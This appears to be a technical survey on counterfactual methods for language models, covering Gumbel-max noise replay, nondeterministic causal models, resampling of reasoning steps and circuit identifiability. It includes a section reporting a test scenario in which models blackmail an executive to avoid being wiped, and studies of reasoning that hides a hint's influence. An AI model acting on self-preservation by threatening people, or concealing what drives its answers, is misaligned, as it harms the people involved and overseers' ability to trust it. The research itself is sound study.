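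The sorted sampler is not stable. Suppose it drew A when A had a probability of 0.45. B, with probability 0.55, came first in the list, so u was at least 0.55. If an intervention raises A's probability to 0.52, A comes first and is drawn only if u is below 0.52. The sampler would therefore always have drawn B instead, even though A became more probable.

Stability does not determine a unique answer when there are three or more tokens. Suppose the probability of A stays at 0.5 while B's falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and C's rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With Gumbel-max, an observed A stays A about 77% of the time and otherwise becomes C. Another stable sampler could produce the same probabilities by keeping every A and C and turning three quarters of the Bs into Cs.

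Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a model of human choice that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In it, each option has a fixed strength plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens this way, with its logits as the strengths, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But a language model's sampler does not have to work this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the assumption that it does as an appeal to precedent.

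Common sampling settings can also break stability. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Suppose k is 2 and the network gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Top-k sampling excludes C, however large its noise. An intervention then changes the probabilities to 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22, so C replaces B in the top two. If C's noise is large enough, the output changes from A to C, even though the intervention raised A's probability by a larger factor than C's.

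### What replayed noise shows about a model

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Ministral. In one test, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but then Maeve used a wish to bring back her lost love, and the story ended happily. Since the noise was the same, the plot changed because the new name shifted the network's probabilities.

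They also replaced random tokens in answers to 2,000 questions. For both models, the regenerated text was closer to the original with replayed noise than with new noise. This also held with top-k and top-p sampling, so the loss of stability seems to have little effect on overall similarity.

In a third experiment, the models generated fictional census records. The men and women in Llama's records had the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the original noise. Most incomes stayed the same or fell when men were changed to women, and most stayed the same or rose when women were changed to men.

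The average change in income is the same for every correct sampler, because the average incomes before and after the change don't depend on which one is used. But the choice of sampler affects how many people's incomes would have stayed exactly the same, and Gumbel-max makes this outcome more common than fresh draws would. A finding that "most people like this would have earned the same" therefore partly reflects the choice of sampler.

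Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to test whether edits to a model change only what they are meant to. They used MEMIT, which rewrites facts by changing MLP weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. They also steered models toward honesty or from male to female biographies, and compared Llama 3 with its instruction-tuned version.

For each edit, the unedited model continued 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia. The researchers inferred the noise behind each continuation and used it to generate a counterfactual with the edited model. Few of the sentences were related to the edits, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. With the same noise, the unedited model would reproduce its own text exactly, so the test can detect even small side effects. MEMIT had the smallest side effects, but even its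 counterfactuals typically differed from the originals by 10–15% in normalized edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other.

Edit distance does not measure how many token choices the edit changed directly, because changing one token changes the network's input for every later token, and those may change as a result. One direct change near the beginning of a sentence can therefore produce a larger distance than several near the end.

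The researchers also collected 75 sentences in which the original model placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too, and in one sentence a museum established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Some of these changes may reasonably follow from the move, since a museum in Rome would probably have had a different founder.

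The 45.4% does not estimate how often the edited model would mention Paris in new text. The researchers selected sentences that mentioned Paris, so the inferred noise tends to make "Paris" more likely, and replaying it has the same effect on the edited model. This bias is small if the original model nearly always wrote "Paris" and larger if it often wrote something else.

### Agents and student writing

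Replaying noise token by token can give odd results when the same token means different things in different situations. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Gumbel-max favors the token "2" because the agent chose it before, so the cautious choice with the bear counts as evidence for a reckless choice with the lion. Also, if the new scene has more options than the old one, the original run has no noise for the extra options.

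One solution starts with a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, such as courage. The steps are to infer the noise behind the feature's observed value, predict the feature's value in the new situation, and sample an action that fits the prediction. This method requires only the ability to sample from the model.

In one experiment, GPT-2 XL was steered from male toward female biographies to estimate what each of 250 biographies would have been with steering. Using a method that infers noise for the profession itself, the most probable profession differed from the original in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for token-by-token replay. The method's design nearly guarantees this result. In another test, on emotions in Reddit comments, an auxiliary language model had to find the relevant features. The most probable feature then changed in 27% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 41% for a small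 Llama model, compared with 54% and 67% for replay.

Pona and colleagues prove that, averaged over the noise, their counterfactuals have the same probabilities as ordinary samples after the intervention. Their method therefore gives the same output probabilities as token-by-token replay under every intervention, but different answers about individual cases. The better answer depends on what the questioner wants to hold fixed. There is a reason to hold caution fixed when asking what a cautious agent would do, but not when asking what this program would have printed.

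*Gumbel Machine*, by McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), uses the noise for a practical purpose. The goal is to show students an improved version of their own writing instead of an unrelated model essay. The method infers the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then asks the model for a version with a higher or lower score and replays the noise at reduced strength:

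T = argmax_v (ℓ_v + βG_v)

A larger β keeps the new text closer to the student's. The table shows the effect of adding replay to a Llama model that the researchers had already trained for the task. Similarity is 1 for identical texts, and score agreement is 1 if an automatic grader always gives the requested score.

| Texts | Replay | Similarity | Score agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School summaries | No | 0.324 | 0.688 |
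| School summaries | Yes (β = 0.1) | 0.391 | 0.668 |
| University essays | No | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| University essays | Yes (β = 0.05) | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replay makes the rewritten summaries somewhat more similar to the students' originals with little downside, but with the longer essays, the rewrites also reach the requested score much less reliably. Four teachers compared the method's rewrites of school summaries with those of a model told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the student's text 62% of the time, but they did not find it significantly more useful overall.

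Students don't write by adding Gumbel noise to logits, and McNichols and colleagues say their counterfactuals describe a stand-in for the student. With β at 0.1 or less, the method also no longer samples from the model's own probabilities. It can control similarity, but its outputs are not evidence of what the student would have written.

### Causal models without noise variables

All these methods assume that the known causes and some hidden noise together determine the output. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops this assumption by letting a function return a set of possible values, or a probability for each, instead of the single value it returns in an ordinary structural causal model.

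Take a patient with a condition that is always fatal without treatment. Let X be 1 if the patient receives treatment and Y be 1 if the patient recovers:

Y = 0 if X = 0, and Y ∈ {0, 1} if X = 1

Suppose a patient goes untreated and dies. An ordinary causal model must contain a hidden fact about whether the treatment would have worked, so either "with treatment, the patient would have recovered" or "with treatment, the patient would have died" is true. In Beckers's model neither is true, and the patient might have recovered with treatment but might also have died.

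Beckers quotes the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who object to unique counterfactuals. They argue that the hidden facts such counterfactuals rely on make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the entire future. Even then, nobody would have the information needed to use those facts, so predictions would still have to be probabilistic.

In Beckers's models, a variable keeps its observed value in the counterfactual case if its direct causes are all the same as in the actual case. If any of them differ, the variable's original set of possible values or probabilities applies. For example, if Alice flipped a coin and it landed heads, it also lands heads in the counterfactual case where she flips it, because nothing has changed, whereas a 50% chance of tails would be a prediction about another flip.

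The models can also give exact answers where ordinary causal models give a range. Suppose patients recover with probability p if treated and q if not. In these models, the chance that a patient would recover with treatment but not without it is p(1 − q). Both probabilities were 1/2 in the earlier drug trial, so the chance is 1/4, while ordinary causal models allow anything from 0 to 1/2. The exact answer requires the model to include every relevant variable. Beckers calls this a very strong assumption, and for patients it usually is. It is much more plausible for a single token, because the weights, the preceding text and the sampling settings determine the token's probabilities.

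Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, applies the idea to generated text. The direct causes of each token include all the text before it. If the prompt changes, the causes of every token in the answer change, so none of the observed tokens are held fixed. We can therefore find out what the model might have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt, as often as we like. This works with any commercial model because it doesn't require access to the sampler.

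Beckers argues that Gumbel-max describes neither the actual program nor the idealized model. The actual program uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, and the program need not combine those numbers with the logits as Gumbel-max does. In the idealized model, the token is random and no noise variable determines it. On this view, replaying Gumbel noise answers the narrower question of what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original.

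Replay keeps outputs close to each other, which is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples. But it also makes it harder to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer.

Under Beckers's approach, even a tiny intervention can sharply lower the chance that an observed output stays the same. With no intervention, an observed A would certainly stay. If an intervention moves A's probability from 0.6 to 0.6001, A has only about a 60% chance of being drawn again. Gumbel-max has no such jump. The jump would be a defect only if something other than chance produced the original A, because otherwise nothing carries over to the changed case.

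*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines an outcome as dependent on a cause if the outcome might have been different had the cause been different. Without top-k or top-p sampling, a language model gives every token some probability, so almost any output might have been different after almost any change to the prompt. This kind of dependence is therefore not very informative unless it comes with a probability.

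### Which answer applies

The answer in the two-token example depends on what the investigator knows about the draw:

| Knowledge of the draw | Would the sampler still have drawn A? |
| --- | --- |
| The sampler's code and its stored noise | Yes or no |
| That the sampler uses Gumbel-max, but not its noise | Yes, with probability 2/3 |
| Only the token probabilities | Yes, with a probability between 0 and 2/3 |
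| That nothing but chance determined the draw | It might have, with probability 0.4 |

Dawid and Senn's objection has less force for a language model than for a patient. The random number generator is deterministic, so if somebody logged its state, there is a fact about what the program would have drawn. An investigator studying one harmful output should use that log and the code that actually ran, rather than a Gumbel-max substitute.

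What the output would have been depends on the sampler as well as the network. After the same change in A's probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the sorted sampler would never have drawn A again, but the fixed-order sampler might have. A researcher who wants to explain the network therefore learns little from the replay beyond the change in probability. Without a log, the researcher can report the range without further assumptions, or report a single number and state the assumption behind it.

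### When a repeated run is not the same run

Logging the random numbers is not enough to reproduce a sampled output if the network's scores also vary between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists what must stay fixed: the weights, the full context, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator, which is the only one of these that setting a seed fixes.

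Other users' requests can change the scores through the batch size, as described earlier. They can also have a more direct effect in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Each expert can have limited capacity, so according to *DiFR* (2025), the experts that process a token can depend on what other people are asking at the same time. Those requests are then exogenous variables in this user's run, and a counterfactual about the run has to hold them fixed.

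Rounding can also change the text when the noise is replayed, because the totals of two tokens can be almost equal. Suppose rounding shifts the log-odds between A and B by 0.01. With Gumbel-max and a probability of 0.6 for A, the shift changes the chosen token about 0.24% of the time. In a text of 1,000 equally uncertain tokens, the chance of at least one change would be about 91%. The risk is lower in real text, where many tokens are nearly certain, but it still grows with the length of the answer.

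An investigator can check for hardware effects by replaying the run without any intervention. If the replay does not reproduce the original text exactly, differences in the counterfactual run may come from the hardware. The deterministic software described earlier solves this problem only while the model, the code and the type of processor stay the same. *DiFR* points out that real deployments often mix different types of processor and software.

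Investigators need still more records for agents, because agents search the web, query databases and run code. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the results of these actions or running the agent in a saved copy of its environment. Recorded results are enough to repeat the original run, but not to work out what would have happened if a support agent had issued a refund instead of asking a question, because the log does not contain the customer's reply to the refund. The investigator would also need a copy of the environment that can respond to new actions, or a model of how it would respond.

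Uncertainty about the environment can also make counterfactuals uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) considers environments that move randomly from one state to the next after each action. If the probabilities of these moves are known only to lie within certain limits, even assuming Gumbel-max gives a range of counterfactual probabilities for actions the agent did not take. But if the agent takes the same action in the same state as before, the result is certain to be the one observed, whichever probabilities within those limits are correct.

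## Measuring the causal effect of a reasoning step by resampling

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often in hundreds of sentences. The sampler draws each token at random, so a prompt defines a distribution over possible texts, and a transcript is one draw from it. Replaying the sampler's noise, as in the previous section, would show how that one transcript might have continued after a change. Resampling instead shows how the change affects the distribution of answers, which is the same for every correct sampler.

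Reading many transcripts is not enough to find out which sentences matter. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), a model decided whether to interview job candidates. Transcripts containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

### Cutting and continuing

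Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give the example of a model that has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal, and this leads it to the right answer. Measuring the effect of that sentence takes three steps:

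1. Keep sentences 1 to 12 and sample 100 continuations, or rollouts. Each begins with a new 13th sentence.
2. Keep sentences 1 to 13 and sample another 100 rollouts.
3. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

This works like a randomized trial. The first 12 sentences are the same in both sets. Everything the model writes next depends only on the text so far and fresh random draws, so a hidden common cause cannot explain a difference in the answers.

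The usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_a p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a when the original sentence is present, and p′(a) is the share when it is absent. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose 90% of the rollouts with the sentence answer 19 and the rest answer 20, while only 60% of those without it answer 19 and the rest answer 20. The divergence is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

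In the real transcript, the model's chance of answering correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues analyzed 20 transcripts from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten math problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. The transcripts averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 rollouts per sentence requires about 14,400 rollouts for a transcript of average length.

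### Replacements that mean the same

Many of the new sentences will paraphrase the original. Suppose 50 of the 100 rollouts without the original sentence begin with a paraphrase of it, and 45 of these end with the answer 19, but only 15 of the other 50 do. The overall rate of 60% combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how much the answer depends on the sentence's content.

Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the replacements with a different meaning:

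importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A)]

S_i is the original sentence, T_i is its replacement, and A and A′ are the answers with and without the original. In the example, this compares 30% with 90%, and the score rises from 0.31 to 1.03. Bogdan and colleagues convert sentences to vectors with a separate model and count two sentences as different in meaning if their vectors' similarity is below the median for the data.

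By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work mattered more than sentences that do calculations. The estimate is very noisy when the model nearly always writes the same thing at a given point, because there are then few different replacements to compare (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*).

### Content that comes back

Even if the replacement says something different, the model may write the missing idea a few sentences later. Redundancy can also hide a step's effect when a researcher changes only that step, because the rest of the transcript may contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the right answer from the other steps. Backup heads similarly hide the effect of removing one component.

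Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling repeatedly. If a sentence close in meaning to the original appears later in the new text, they cut the text at that sentence and sample again. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then compute a stricter score, called importance++, from rollouts in which the content never returns:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

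They applied this to a test scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival." The researchers took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

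Self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4 rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which is roughly the score for a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points when two outcomes are equally likely. Adding self-preservation sentences to the reasoning also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had higher scores. The ordinary importance score hardly distinguished between the categories.

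Importance++ selects runs by whether the content returns, which the replacement itself affects. Selecting runs by something that happens later can create a false effect, as in the earlier example of a monitor that flagged some runs. Resampling each time the content returns helps, since it redirects a run instead of discarding it, but runs in which the content keeps returning still drop out. This bias matters most for planning sentences. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without some plan to do so, so rollouts that never contain such a plan will include little blackmail, whatever made the plan disappear. The result for self-preservation is more convincing because the experiment that added sentences gave the same answer without selecting rollouts by their later text.

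The low score means that stating the motive does little to cause the blackmail. The models may still have the motive, since the prompt still contains the news of the shutdown after the sentence is removed. Macar and colleagues also do not treat their result as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

### Edits that the model ignores or corrects

One way to test a reasoning step with less compute is to write a new sentence by hand, insert it and let the model continue. This edit is off-policy if the model would probably not have written the sentence at that point. An on-policy edit uses a sentence that the model could plausibly have written there. To make one, Macar and colleagues sample many next sentences from the model and keep those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

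In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy edits hardly changed the final decision, whether the inserted sentences were written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts. On-policy edits had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion, including results from a separate test on math problems.

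| Task | Inserted sentence | Model ignored it | Model acknowledged it but kept its plan | Model changed its plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Hand-written | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Hand-written | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Math | Hand-written | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
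| Math | Resampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled and hand-written sentences changed the model's immediate plan about equally often but had very different effects on its final decision. A likely explanation is that the model often returned to its original plan after a hand-written sentence was inserted. On math problems, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than hand-written ones, so on-policy edits do not always have the stronger immediate effect.

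Hand-written and resampled sentences may also differ in content. One hand-written edit was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could apply to anything, while a resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to a particular idea about how to get Kyle's passcode. Some of the advantage of resampling may come from such specific objections rather than from the sentences being on-policy. The estimands also differ, because resampling estimates what happens when the model itself comes to doubt its plan, while a hand-written edit estimates what happens when someone else inserts the doubt. A developer who wants to control a model by editing its reasoning needs the estimate from hand-written edits.

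### When the token limit creates a breakthrough

A limit on rollout length can make an ordinary sentence look decisive. Suppose a problem takes 4,000 tokens to solve and each rollout can add only 1,000. Rollouts that start before about the 3,000th token reach the limit before they finish, so the sentence at that point seems to cause success, whatever its content.

To control for this, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compares continuing a partial solution with starting over, using the same total number of tokens. The study tested two small models on 89 math problems, for 178 model-problem pairings. In 84 pairings the problem counted as unsolved, and in 43 the model could solve it almost immediately, which leaves 51 where a breakthrough might have occurred partway through. In 37 of these, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens was enough. Only one pairing met Bulut's criteria for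 a partial solution whose value fresh computation could not match.

Continuing from a long partial solution still succeeded more often than starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could compare the two at exactly the same total length. Giving the fresh attempt a larger token budget usually closed the gap, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

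Resampling can also trace an influence that the model never mentions. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the hint "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model then chooses B more often without mentioning the professor. The hint can affect the answer directly, since it is still in the prompt when the model answers, or indirectly, with the reasoning as a mediator.

A researcher can separate the two routes by moving reasoning written with the hint into a prompt without it. Any remaining shift toward B must come through the reasoning. This shift is the pure indirect effect from the section on activation patching, with text in place of an activation. Suppose the hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 60%, and the model answers B in 50% of runs when this reasoning is put in the prompt without the hint. The reasoning then accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points. The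 other 10 come from the direct route and any interaction between the two routes.

A complete transcript usually states the answer, so moving all of it is not very informative. Macar and colleagues therefore moved the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 rollouts each time. They used 40 questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a transcript that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

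As the researchers moved more sentences from the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. The model without the hint did not immediately reject the biased reasoning. The researchers call this pattern "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint.

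The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers selected transcripts that ended in the hinted answer. A transcript written without a hint that ended in the same wrong answer might show a similar rise. Comparing answer rates shows that the hint had an effect, but to attribute the shape of the curve to the hint, the researchers would also need matched transcripts written without it.

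*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) mentions this missing control and applies the method to 40 medical transcripts. Half of the questions included a false clinical claim, and the other half included only an assertion that a wrong option was correct. Again, the transcripts gave the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. The chance of the wrong answer reached 50% at a median of 35% of the way through the reasoning with the false claims, and 72% with the bare assertions. A false fact may affect the reasoning earlier than a suggested answer does, but models may also commit late to answers for which they have no particular evidence.

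Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, so they object to classifying reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer, as some researchers do. They measured the indirect effect in three small models on three sets of questions. With the professor's hint, it was clearly different from zero for every combination of model and question set. However, their automatic judge detected only 31% of the mentions of a hint, so some of the reasoning it classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned the professor.

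Whether a transcript mentions the hint also depends partly on chance. Zaman and Srivastava sampled repeatedly and looked at the runs in which the model followed the professor's hint. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 such runs mentioned the hint was close to 90%. More samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares.

Job applications are a more realistic case of an influence that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a model the same résumé under different names and grouped similar sentences from its reasoning. Resampling showed, for example, that the sentence "But the question is whether to interview" tended to make an interview more likely. Such sentences appeared at different rates in the model's reasoning about Black female and White male candidates. In a regression, these differences accounted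 for 77.5% of the name's effect on decisions, averaged over eight résumés. That figure is less certain than the resampling results because it comes from correlations between sentences and decisions, and earlier reasoning can affect both.

### Rival measures of importance

Researchers have proposed several other measures, which can rank the same steps differently. The table applies four measures to the invented example, in which the answer is right 90% of the time with the original sentence, 60% with whatever the model normally writes at that point, and 30% with a sentence that means something else.

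| Measure | What it compares | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence without a filter | The original sentence with all replacements | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual importance | The original sentence with replacements that differ in meaning | 1.03 |
| Advantage | The success rate with the original sentence minus the normal rate | +0.30 |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | Whether the same case would succeed with the original and fail with a different sentence | 0.60 to 0.70 |

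Advantage comes from reinforcement learning, and Du and colleagues use it to measure the importance of reasoning steps:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of a reasoning step a is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the chance of success from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding a. Success can mean a correct answer or the same answer as in the original transcript. Unlike the KL divergence, the advantage shows whether a step raises or lowers the chance of success, and it is unaffected by shifts in probability among answers that don't count as success.

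A step can have zero advantage even if the solution needs it. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. If a strong model reliably works out part of the expression, writing that part down does not change the model's chance of success, but replacing the step with something else might cause an error. Advantage is better for finding where a run's chance of success changed, and counterfactual importance is better for finding content that the answer depends on.

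The last row of the table adapts one of Pearl's definitions. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines three probabilities. Sufficiency is the chance that using a chain of reasoning would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Necessity is the chance that corrupting a step would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The combined probability is the chance that the answer would be right with the original step and wrong with the corrupted one.

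As with the perfect drug trial, success rates generally give only a range for this last probability. If the success rate is p with the original step and q with the replacement, the probability lies between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). When the original step always succeeds, p is 1 and both limits equal 1 − q. Yu and colleagues use this special case to score steps and delete those with low scores.

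On grade-school math problems, this method reduced one model's reasoning from an average of 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. It is evidently useful for shortening reasoning, although it had access to the right answers. It is rougher as a causal measurement because it treats a chain that gave the right answer once as one that always succeeds. It also relies on a separate model to judge whether the altered reasoning is coherent.

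Some measures don't require generating new reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts the text after each token, forces the model to answer immediately, and compares the probability of the final answer with its probability after the full text. The score is the average difference over all the cuts. It measures what the model can already answer at each cut, not the answer it would reach if it kept reasoning. In the binary-digits problem, forced answers don't reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model has only started the conversion and cannot yet give the right answer.

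Forced answers are better suited to finding when a model's answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tracked the probability of the answer after each step and found that it often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

If a cue settles the answer before any reasoning, the later steps may have no measurable effect. Du and colleagues tested this by asking a small model to judge who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. Without a cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did. This drop is also compatible with nudged reasoning, because the cue stayed in the prompt during resampling, so every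 rollout was exposed to it regardless of the earlier steps.

### Judging importance by reading

People and automated graders often judge reasoning steps by their text. Du and colleagues tested how well language models can do this, using resampling to determine which steps mattered. In one transcript, a model working on a geometry problem wrote two sentences that look equally important but had different effects. When it wrote that it might have made "an error in the problem setup", its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it suspected an error in "the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

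The main test used math solutions by a small model, in which only about 2% of steps had an effect of more than 10 percentage points. Models that only read the solutions were poor at finding these steps. The researchers then trained models for the task and examined the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the top-ranked steps mattered, about as many as the noise in the measurements allowed, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. Mistakes may be easier to recognize than insights, and in wrong solutions the important step was often the statement of the final answer. The comparison did not include humans, so how well they would do is unknown.

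### From the text to the computation

Resampling a sentence changes the text and every later activation that depends on it. A difference in the answers shows that this combined change matters, but not how. The effect might come from the sentence's meaning, a particular word, or something the network computed while generating the sentence. A null result is just as ambiguous, because the network may have computed the answer before outputting it, or may keep information in activations that come from the prompt.

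Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the network's predictions for each later sentence changed. This estimates direct effects between sentences, while resampling measures total effects. The two sets of results agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects, and blocking attention can also put the network into unusual states. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead fits a structural causal model to a single transcript. This takes less compute than resampling and measures effects on the text the model wrote, but its variables are still pieces of text.

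A more direct approach is to intervene on the computation that produces a step. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes selected parameters of the model and measures how much the model's confidence in the answer changes. But if those parameters also help produce other steps, the change in confidence may not be due to the chosen step alone.

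## Why several explanations can fit the same interventions

Suppose a network copies a binary input X into two units, A and B, and outputs Y = A OR B. To find which circuit makes Y equal X, researchers commonly set every unit outside a proposed circuit to zero and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit {A} passes this test because Y = A = X when B is zero. The circuit {B} passes for the same reason, as does {A, B}, where no unit is set to zero. The test rules out only the empty circuit, which always outputs 0.

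Identifiability applies to explanations as well as to estimands. Here three circuits fit the evidence, so a researcher who reports only one has chosen arbitrarily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which gives this example, points out that asking for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because {A} and {B} are equally small. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so a researcher can't choose between them using any criterion that treats the two units alike.

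Forcing the units one at a time answers the question. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit's prediction does not change when we intervene on a unit outside that circuit.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | X | X | X | X |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| do(A = 0) | X | 0 | X | X |
| do(B = 1) | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
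| do(B = 0) | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. In general, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E_q[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where q is a query, such as the output under do(A = 1), and D measures how far apart two answers are. If the five rows are equally likely and X is 1 half the time, {A} and {B} each give the wrong output 20% of the time and {A, B} never does. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. When some candidate answers every query correctly, adding queries can only shrink the class of perfect explanations.

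### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how large these classes are in trained networks. They trained small networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, a computer can check every possible circuit. The researchers tested two strategies:

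- **Circuit first.** Find a part of the network that does the task alone, then work out what its neurons compute. A circuit passes if its output matches the network's on every input. An interpretation gives each neuron a cutoff, which turns its activation into 0 or 1, and a logic gate such as AND or OR. It passes if every gate gives the right value for its neuron.
- **Algorithm first.** Write down a formula for XOR and search for neurons that hold its intermediate values. An alignment passes if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

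In one XOR network, 85 circuits passed. They had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas on this network, and both passed, with 159 alignments in total.

Their detailed results for a second XOR network help explain such large numbers. One neuron in its second hidden layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when exactly one is 1. The neuron represents "the inputs are not both 1" if the cutoff for counting it as on is low, and already represents XOR if the cutoff is high. Each reading fits into a complete interpretation of the circuit.

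The choice of gate can be ambiguous too. This neuron receives two values from the layer before, "not both" and "neither". With the low cutoff, its value fits either an OR of the two or a copy of "not both". These gates differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no real input can produce. A researcher could force that combination, but the result might be weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

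Some of the explanations differ only in notation. Four formulas passed for the second network, including these two, where P and Q are the inputs:

¬(P ∧ Q) ∧ (P ∨ Q)

¬((P ∧ Q) ∨ ¬(P ∨ Q))

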